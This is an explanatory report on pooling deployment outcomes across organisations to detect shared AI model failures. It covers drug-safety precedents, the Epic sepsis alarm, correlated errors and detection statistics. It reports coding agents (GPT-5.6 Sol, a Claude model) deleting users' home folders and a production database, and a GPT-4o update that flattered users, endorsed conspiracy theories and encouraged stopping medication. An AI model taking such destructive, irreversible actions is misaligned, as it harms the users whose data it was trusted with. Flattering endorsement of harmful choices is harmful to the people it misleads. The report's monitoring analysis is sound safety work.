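# Pooling deployment outcomes to find failures shared by many users of the same AI model

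## What pooled outcome reporting is and who sees what today

Pooled outcome reporting means collecting records of what happened after many organisations used the same product, and searching them for failures that no single organisation could recognise from its own records. Drug regulators have done this since the 1960s. Researchers have proposed doing it for AI models because thousands of organisations may use the same model, and a fault in it can affect all of them. It remains unclear whether a central body (a regulator or other institution that would receive and analyse data from many organisations) should do this for AI, and whether the data would be good enough to act on.

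In July 2026 users of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the US company OpenAI, began to complain that it had destroyed their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three losses. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost nearly every file on his Mac when the model ran a command that deletes files permanently. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian programmer, lost the contents of a live database. A third user, Kudish, recovered from backups. To a single firm, any of these would look like a one-off with an ordinary explanation, such as a vague instruction or overly generous permissions. One user can do little more than compare the model with others he has used. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes the owner of a deleted production database, who said that this had never happened to him with any other model.

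OpenAI could compare cases, and it found a common pattern in "a handful of reports", according to a 16 July statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. The users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to their machines without a sandbox, a sealed-off area in which commands cannot touch real files. The model then tried to redefine HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake.

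That pattern explains a wiped personal folder, but it does not obviously explain what happened to Lemos's database, where the model's on-screen explanation was that it had run destructive tests by mistake. Sottiaux described the pattern only as the most common one, so even a handful of reports may mix two faults. OpenAI also called the deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Working out how rare they are requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which the failure could have happened. The handful of reports leaves out anyone who blamed themselves, restored a backup and carried on. eWeek reports that OpenAI had found in its own tests that the model was slightly less reliable than its predecessor at leaving protected user data alone, but the particular mistake with the personal folder came to light only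 after users lost data.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains a model and supplies it to others (EU law says "provider") | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses a model in its own product, service or operations | A software firm that runs Codex on its servers |
| Outcome data | Records of what followed the use of a model, good results included | A log of 10,000 coding tasks that shows whether the firm kept, corrected or reversed each piece of work |
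| Incident | An event in which an AI system contributed to harm | The loss of Lemos's database |
| Near miss | An event that could have become an incident but did not | The same deletion command, stopped by a sandbox |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which a failure could have occurred | The number of Codex tasks with full access and no sandbox |
| Spontaneous report | A report that someone sends because they noticed a problem | A complaint on Codex's public issue tracker |
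| Reporting rate | The share of real incidents that someone reports | Five reports from 100 deletions: 5% |
| Signal | A pattern in pooled data that suggests a new problem and calls for investigation, without yet proving a cause | Several users of one model lose their personal folders in the same week |
| Systematic failure | A failure that recurs across deployers because it comes from the model they share | The mistake with the HOME setting |
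| Model version | The exact release of a model, with its settings | The July release of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a given effort setting |

"Incident" is the hardest of these terms to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires actual harm. So, for the most part, does the EU's AI Act, whose reporting duties cover only "serious" incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts events that came close to harm. Kudish's backups worked, so one register might log his case as an incident with little damage and another as a near miss.

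Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts once or many times. Counting every recurrence would make a pooled total some indication of how often failures occur, while merging recurrences into one entry would give a fault that hit five users the same weight as one that hit five thousand.

A report that omits the model version can point to the wrong product. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex kept the July release under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the update's system card (a developer's published account of its tests), distinguishes the two versions by month. A complaint from that August that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could concern either. Users don't always choose the version. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion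 safeguards* describes a deletion by Claude, Anthropic's model family. A safety mechanism had automatically moved the user to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed to it.

### Who holds which data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces the supply chain from the company that trains a model, to the host that runs it on servers, to the company that builds an application on it. One company can fill every role, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, but often different companies fill them. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large, and Duolingo built its language-learning product Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4.

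The host processes the prompts and answers, so a developer that hosts its own model can see what people asked and what the model replied. This access is limited because deployers and users expect confidentiality, but Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still analyse the traffic anonymously for safety monitoring.

Developers seldom learn what happened after their model was used. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI scribe, a tool that writes up doctors' appointments, that tends to make errors when patients must take medicines on a schedule. The developer of the underlying model might have the transcript and the draft note, but the note would look like any other. Records of the doctor's correction, and of the later admission of a patient who took the wrong dose, stay at the hospital. The hospital can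 connect these facts for its own patients, but it can't tell whether the scribe makes the same error at other hospitals.

Developers can see somewhat more of the outcome when the model is used as a coding agent. The command that wiped Shumer's files came from the model, so the developer could have a record of it. That record would not show whether the files had a backup or how much harm their loss caused.

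The person harmed may have the least information about what happened. For example, a loan applicant's refusal letter need not mention that a model was used in the decision. An applicant who does not know that AI was involved cannot report the harm as an AI incident.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. A cloud company that hosts a copy still processes the usage data, but the developer may see none of it. If deployers run the model on their own hardware, the records are spread across many small hosts, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting them at scale would be difficult. The developer may then learn of a failure from a public complaint, like everyone else.

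According to Sidhu and colleagues, no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm. Automated monitoring does not close this gap. In an analysis they cite of incidents in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Software can probably detect a faltering cloud service more easily than a plausible but wrong medical note, so monitors may well miss a larger share of failures elsewhere. Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho write in the Stanford HAI policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that private companies hold most of the information on how models perform after release, and that policymakers and the public cannot access it.

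### Three kinds of post-deployment information

Stein and colleagues sort the information that arises after release into three categories, which later work has taken over.

**Integration and usage data** describe where a model runs and how much it is used, including the number of users, the volume of requests by industry or region, and the applications that build on it. Hosts usually hold these figures, which are needed to estimate exposure.

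**Application-level usage data** describe how people use a particular application, such as whether a request concerns therapy or screening job applicants, and which tools the model can operate. Deployers usually hold these data. In the deletion case, these data would include the settings that mattered, namely full access and no sandbox.

**Impact and incident data** describe consequences, from a single injury or near miss to slow changes in employment. They come from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics, and no organization is the obvious one to hold them.

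To calculate how often GPT-5.6 deletes a personal folder when it has full access, someone would have to divide the number of deletions by the number of full-access tasks on the same model version. Different companies may hold these two figures and use different names for the same model. This is why Stein and colleagues speak of "interconnected" monitoring and think governments have to be involved.

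Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each category for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Researchers often reconstruct integration data from surveys, public registries and companies' voluntary accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have released anonymised usage statistics, but only at a high level. Application-level practices are inconsistent and rarely follow a standard. The incident repositories are voluntary, and their records are incompatible. Of the unsolved problems the paper lists, linking all three categories matters most for pooling, because more data of any single kind would still leave the rate unknown.

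### News catalogues, report streams and full collection

People use "incident reporting" for three quite different activities, and much confusion about what AI already has comes from treating them as one.

A news catalogue gathers published stories about AI harm, and the OECD runs one that scans headlines worldwide. Its entry for the July deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), combines losses that several users suffered separately into one record with an AI-generated summary. That suits a catalogue of events, but the record can't be used to count the individual losses. Dai and colleagues observe that such catalogues allow little more than rough tallies of news events by type and severity. Many entries do not concern a model's failure. One of their examples is a story about New Orleans police who used facial recognition despite a ban,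 where the harm came from the decision to use the system.

A stream of reports about one product gives a closer view of how a model behaves. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report on Codex's public issue tracker, the user lasertiger put the cost of a later failure at more than $10,000. The report gives the Codex version, subscription type, model, effort setting and operating system. An analyst can use fields like these to group complaints that share a cause. Dai and colleagues would want a mechanism that also aggregates reports over time and ties certain patterns to action, such as a return to the previous model version. They knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

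Social media sometimes pools reports of a model's failures by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues caution that this fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, and that reports of a fault that affected only a small group and produced no striking screenshots would not have spread.

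Full collection records every use, including the uneventful ones. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts batches of Claude conversations into clusters by topic, comes closest to this coverage because it does not depend on user complaints. However, the conversations usually don't show what a user later did with an answer, and Clio covers only one developer's model.

Suppose that users run a coding agent with full access two million times in a month, and that it wipes a personal folder in 40 of those runs. A news catalogue might list one of these incidents. If one in ten affected users files a report, the issue tracker will hold four reports, enough to prompt an investigation if someone reads them together. Only a record of every run and its outcome would show that the failure rate is one in 50,000 and whether the next model version lowers it.

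### The origin in drug safety

Thalidomide is the model case for pooled outcome reporting. In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in roughly 10,000 children. A doctor who delivered any of these children typically saw only one or two. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it that November. They could make the link partly because such malformations are otherwise rare. A drug that raised the frequency of something common, such as heart attacks, would have been much harder to catch this way.

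Clinical trials could not fill the gap, because they enrol relatively few people and tend to exclude those with other illnesses. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme in which ten countries pooled their reports of suspected drug reactions. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run the database since 1978, and by 2014 it held more than 10 million reports. Analysts now use statistical tests to search it for unusual combinations of drug and symptom.

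The recent AI proposals borrow from this tradition but would collect information from different groups. Dai and colleagues would start with reports from the public. They cite the US vaccine reporting system, in which health agencies compare reports of a condition with its normal frequency. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, stood out in this comparison after COVID-19 vaccination. The Stanford HAI brief proposes collecting reports from developers and downstream users, through a system that governments could build in stages without a large new agency. Stein and colleagues would have governments also request usage figures from companies, because complaints alone cannot show how much a system is used.

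## Why a shared model's failures escape each deployer

A deployer can keep careful records and still miss a fault in the model it uses. The failure may be too rare for one organisation to see twice, too similar to the errors everyone expects, or too mild each time to count as an incident. It may also lead every firm that uses the model to refuse the same person, while each firm sees only a single ordinary refusal.

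The simplest reason a deployer misses a shared failure is that the failure is rare. In the earlier example, a coding agent wiped 40 personal folders a month across two million runs. If 400 firms shared those runs equally and the losses fell at random, about 362 firms would see no loss that month, 36 would see one, and two would see more than one.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals could not compare

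Frequent failures can be harder to notice than rare ones if staff regard some error as normal. This happened with a hospital alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, a fairly simple statistical formula turned a patient's records into a risk score between 0 and 100, and a score above the hospital's cutoff set off an alert.

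In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model that covered 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the result at 63%, below the 76–83% Epic had reported. The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it went off for nearly one in five of all patients. Staff had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

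Hospitals had used the model for up to three years by then. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, offers the explanation that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge how the model performs across a population. A nurse who answers a false alarm learns only that this patient is fine, and every alarm system produces some false alarms. When the model misses a patient with sepsis, a doctor usually makes the diagnosis anyway, and nobody has a reason to report the miss. A hospital can find the model's miss rate only by reviewing all its sepsis cases, including those without an alert.

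Many hospitals do not do this kind of work. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, 61% of the 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models in one survey checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% checked for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often. Vendors do not make up for this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug and device regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose formal tests of whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a set margin from its level before deployment. Such tests suit a model that gets worse, but if a model was weak from the start, a hospital that compares this year with last year will find no fall. To detect the weakness, it would need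 a figure from elsewhere based on the same definition of sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores recorded after a clinician had acted, so the model got no credit for spotting patients whom staff were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what to count. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had ignored two earlier studies. Epic (2021) also pointed to an independent study in which its alarm led to faster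 antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Both results can be true, since an alarm may speed up treatment at one hospital and still rank patients poorly at another.

Later tests suggest that Michigan was not an isolated case, although results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results of 47–83% for the first version, so it did worse than chance in at least one place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of several Epic tools. The sepsis model averaged 65%, below the range Epic had given, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of these studies concerned its first-generation models.

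Epic had begun developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version came out in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version scored 65–84% and the new one 82–92%. At a cutoff that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74–87% of the patients the new version flags still turn out not to have sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals ran the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

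The case is good evidence that a weak model can run in hundreds of hospitals without most of its users noticing. It is weaker evidence that a central body is needed, because Michigan found the problem with its own records and researchers. The other hospitals had nobody to do the same work for them. A central body with outcome data from even a few of them, labelled the same way, might have checked the model's performance a year or two earlier, and it could have told every hospital that used the model.

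### Harms too mild to count

An incident system needs a threshold because it would otherwise get more complaints than it could handle. But a large harm can consist entirely of events below that threshold.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) set out eight criteria for deciding which incidents a higher authority should hear about. The criteria include whether AI helped to cause the harm, how severe the harm was on a five-level scale, and whether it could spread across borders. The framework classifies an incident as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for shared information or support, or "discard". When the team applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

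Two of the escalated cases consisted of many small harms. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, below the level 4 at which severity triggers escalation. The other case concerned psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, where no single exchange stands out. Both cases met the framework's criteria for escalation because one criterion covers the combined harm of incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU's AI Act or in SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

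Two things weaken this result. The paper reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when the team applied the scale's written descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding categories together. Escalating them therefore depended on an overall judgement that the written scale did not quite support. The ten incidents were also already known, so the exercise tested how the rules sort a case once somebody has described it, which is easier than finding the case among thousands of unremarkable records.

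EU financial law already requires firms to check every month for recurring technology failures. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), minor failures count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. The rule exempts the smallest firms.

Suppose a bank's payment service fails three times in six months for the same reason. Each failure affects a different 4% of the service's clients and costs the bank €40,000. None crosses the thresholds for a major incident, which are 10% of clients and €100,000 in losses. Together they affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them as a major incident.

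Suppose three banks use the same AI model and each suffers one of these failures. Each has only one incident to count, so none has to report. The regulation's stated reason for the rule is that repeated incidents can reveal weaknesses in a firm's own risk management, so it makes sense that each firm counts only its own. To detect a fault in a shared model, someone would have to apply the same rule across firms, and would need to receive reports of the minor incidents.

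Adding up harms also fails to give a useful alarm when the harm never stops. If a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people leaves a small share of them worse off every week, the total is always above any sensible threshold, so a regulator would have to treat the alarm as permanent or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which accept some fraud and act when losses rise above a set tolerance. For AI, this would mean agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and investigating when a rate jumps or keeps climbing. The approach needs a reliable baseline, which Gomez and colleagues expect will probably require data from several developers.

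### The same person, refused everywhere

A firm can measure its own error rate perfectly and still miss some harms. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere. If every employer's screening software makes the same mistake about her, she cannot get a job, but each employer sees only its own rejection.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far failures pile up on the same people:

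ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

The ratio's denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if the systems erred independently. Suppose three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, they would jointly reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of applicants. If they in fact jointly reject 2%, the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The maximum in this example is 100, when all three systems reject exactly the same 10%.

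Each firm's own error rate is 10% whether the ratio is 1 or 100, so a firm cannot work out the ratio through internal checks. Calculating it requires linking each person's results across firms, which raises privacy problems. Bommasani and colleagues also give a version for groups, which compares failure rates by race or age, for example, and does not require tracing individuals.

Researchers expected systems built from shared parts to fail the same people more often. Sharing training data did reliably increase this overlap in failures. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how they adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model produced more overlap than adjusting the whole model.

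Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to products on the market. They used records of nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu, collected between 2020 and 2022. The systems judged the sentiment of texts, read emotions from faces or recognised spoken commands, with three systems for each task and eleven datasets in all. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same input more often than independence would predict. Their published error rates give these ratios for three of the datasets:

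| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial emotion) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | about 4 |
| WAIMAI (text sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | about 22 |
| AMNIST (spoken commands) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The ratio of observed to expected joint failures can be high even when few people are affected. AMNIST has by far the highest ratio, but all three systems failed together on only one recording in 500, compared with about one face in seven. More accurate systems can have higher ratios because the joint failure rate expected by chance is so small. A central body would want to see both the ratio and the share of people affected.

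Toups and colleagues also studied what happens when one of the systems improves. On average, inputs that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the improved system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's text system raised its average accuracy on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. It fixed 78 of the failures it shared with both Baidu and Google but created 78 new shared failures, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong stayed the same.

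People can also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues found that the errors of two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions overlapped even more than those of two AI models. But the models' overlap depended on skin colour. Their joint failures were 8.2 percentage points above the level expected by chance for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no clear difference by skin colour.

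All of these systems predate today's general-purpose language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when from different companies. A failure that most leading models share would be hard to spot by comparing one model with the others, since none of them would stand out.

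Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by its model. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If all of them used one model for the same job description, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the few applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

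Whether such overlap points to a shared fault depends on the baseline it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" rests on the analyst's choice of baseline, and that a question's difficulty can be judged only relative to a particular population of models. In the example of the three systems with a ratio of 20, suppose 2% of applicants had sent unreadable scans. Every system would fail these applicants, and the ratio would be about 20 even if the systems had nothing in common.

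Toups and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for only part of their results. For difficulty alone to explain them, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be some 3.5 times as hard as average. The systems also sometimes all failed on images that human labellers found easy. Toups and colleagues add, correctly, that the cause makes no difference to a person whom every system has failed, but it matters a great deal to a central body, which would have to decide whether to target the model or the scanners.

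### Failures that stay local

Some failures do not come from the model, or come from it only under one deployer's conditions. For instance, the folder deletions of July 2026 happened partly because users chose to run the model without a sandbox.

The sepsis alarm's performance varied in this way between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The first version did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Wong and colleagues found that, to catch 60% of cases, the second version needed a cutoff of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If a central body had advised every hospital to use 37, Michigan would have missed more patients. All four health systems had also retrained the model on their own records, so in a sense they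 no longer shared one model.

Deployers of language models change far more than a cutoff. They write their own instructions, connect their own documents and tools, and serve users with different needs and languages. If a law firm instructs a model to support every statement with a case, the model may invent cases that it would never have given a bank's customers. Pooled data could at least show that invented citations are common at this firm and rare elsewhere, and therefore not a general fault of the model. Someone would still have to read the firm's prompts and logs to find the instruction responsible.

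## How much data it takes to detect a rare failure

Rare failures don't arrive at regular intervals. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 tasks may fail twice in one week and then not at all for a month. Someone watching these counts can therefore raise a false alarm by mistaking bad luck for a fault, or miss a real fault because the count happened to be low. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real fault of a given size. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter limit on false alarms lowers the power.

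Suppose 200 deployers use the same model, and each runs 20,000 tasks a month. A bad outcome, such as a deleted folder, normally occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and a faulty model version doubles that rate. Each deployer would average 0.2 events a month normally and 0.4 with the fault.

### One deployer against two hundred

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. A deployer with an expected count of 0.2 has an 82% chance of seeing no events, a 16% chance of seeing one and just under a 2% chance of seeing two or more.

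Suppose the deployer accepts a false alarm in at most 5% of months. Raising an alarm at the first event would exceed that limit, because 18% of normal months have at least one event. The deployer must therefore wait for at least two events in a month. The faulty version produces that many in only about 6% of months, which is the test's power. An alarm would also be weak evidence of a fault, because even without one, three or four of the 200 deployers would on average see two or more events each month.

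Together the deployers run four million tasks a month and expect 40 events normally and 80 with the fault. An alarm set at 52 events keeps the false alarm rate below 5% and would miss the fault in about one month in 2,900.

| Data | Expected events, normal | Expected events, faulty | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer, 1 month | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.8% | 6% |
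| One deployer, 50 months | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 200 deployers, 1 month | 40 | 80 | 52 | 3.9% | over 99.9% |
| 200 deployers, 1 month, 5% of events reported | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 200 deployers, 6 months, 5% of events reported | 12 | 24 | 19 | 3.7% | 87% |

A single deployer would need 50 months of records to reach a power of 84%, while the pool collects the same number of tasks in about a week.

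Statistical power depends partly on the amount of data, the size of the increase and the normal rate of the event, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024). A deployer needs less help from pooled data to detect a fault that causes a large increase. If the faulty version made the outcome ten times as common, a single deployer would expect two events a month and have a 59% chance of reaching its alarm threshold.

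### What a clean record proves

Most deployers in the example will see no failures in a given month, and may take this as a sign that the model is safe. They can use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

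After 20,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 15 per 100,000, more than seven times the faulty version's rate. To rule out the faulty version's rate, a deployer would need 150,000 tasks without a failure, which would take seven and a half months. Even a healthy version has only a 22% chance of completing that many tasks without a failure.

The same arithmetic limits tests before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a test with no failures should shift the odds between a higher and a lower failure rate. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the odds that it fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000 are multiplied by only 0.77. By the same formula, a month with no failures at one deployer multiplies the odds of the faulty version by 0.82. A month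 with one failure multiplies them by 1.6, so either result is weak evidence.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial way around this. They measure the probability that each test query produces a bad answer, instead of drawing one answer and marking it good or bad. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to estimate the risk among a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is too coarse to detect a doubling of the risk. The method also needs test queries that resemble real use, and somebody must already have thought of the behaviour to test for.

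### When most failures go unreported

The pooled counts of 40 and 80 hold only if every bad outcome reaches the central body. If deployers report only 5% of them, the expected counts fall to 2 and 4. The alarm threshold is then six reports, and the power drops to 21%. Random noise added to protect privacy would barely affect counts of 40 and 80 but could hide the difference between 2 and 4.

Six months of reports would raise the power to 87% if the reporting rate stayed the same. But a rise in that rate from 5% to 10% would double the count, just as the fault does. Hammad and colleagues point out that media attention and lawsuits can cause such a rise. Deployers may also deliberately report less.

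A central body can calculate a lower bound on harm without knowing the exact reporting rate, as long as it knows the most that reporting could differ between groups. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They compare groups of people, but the reasoning also works for model versions. If reports per task double after an update, and reporting itself can't have risen by more than 25%, then the true failure rate is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times what it was. The weak point is the 25% limit, which somebody has to justify with other data.

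Complete records from a few deployers can be more useful than scattered reports from all of them. Ten deployers that log every outcome would supply the same expected counts, 2 and 4, as all 200 deployers reporting 5% of their outcomes, and nobody would have to guess the reporting rate. Fifty such deployers would give a power of 84% within a month. But logging every outcome is expensive. Dolin and colleagues note that the true outcomes needed to check a clinical model often arrive late, cost a lot to establish or never become available.

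US vaccine monitoring uses both approaches. Anyone can send a report to the national reporting system, but it lacks a count of the people vaccinated, so analysts can only compare reports with one another. The Vaccine Safety Datalink draws on the medical records of whole health plans. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), it began in 1990 with four plans and grew to ten, with more than nine million members at any one time. Its records show who received a vaccine, so analysts can calculate how many events to expect.

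### Why pooled tasks can be worth less than they seem

The Poisson calculation treats each failure as independent of the rest. In practice, one bad instruction in a firm's prompt, or one script that repeats a failing task 300 times, can produce a burst of failures with a single cause. The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

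Here m is the number of tasks per deployer, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks at the same deployer. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. With m = 20,000 and r = 0.0001, the design effect is 1 + 19,999 × 0.0001, or almost exactly 3. The pool's four million tasks are then as informative as about 1.3 million independent ones. The expected counts become about 13 and 27, and the power falls to roughly 89%.

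For an event this rare, a correlation of 0.0001 means heavy clustering. It would arise if all of each month's failures came from one in eleven deployers, with a different set of deployers each month. If the same deployers had high rates every month, the central body could compare each with its own past and lose much less statistical power. To limit the effect of new bursts, it could count each deployer at most once a month. In the original example, without clustering, the expected number of deployers with at least one failure rises from 36 to 66 when the fault appears. That increase is still easy to detect, and the script that failed 300 times adds only one to the count.

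Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only some kinds of work. Suppose the faulty version doubles failures only for law firms, and ten of the 200 deployers are law firms. The expected total rises from 40 to 42, and the chance of an alarm is about 7%. Testing the law firms separately raises that chance to only 21%, because their expected number of failures is just 2 normally and 4 with the fault.

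A change in the mix of tasks can reverse a comparison, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In the table below, the new version fails twice as often as the old one on both short and long tasks, yet its overall failure rate is lower.

| Tasks | Old version: failures / tasks | Rate per 100,000 | New version: failures / tasks | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 / 2,000,000 | 0.2 | 14 / 3,500,000 | 0.4 |
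| Long | 36 / 2,000,000 | 1.8 | 18 / 500,000 | 3.6 |
| All | 40 / 4,000,000 | 1.0 | 32 / 4,000,000 | 0.8 |

This could happen if deployers with long, risky tasks waited before they switched to the new version. An analyst can correct for this by applying the old version's failure rates to the new version's mix of tasks. That gives 16 expected failures, 7 on short tasks and 9 on long ones. The new version had 32, twice as many, so the fault is visible again. The correction works only if deployers record which tasks were long.

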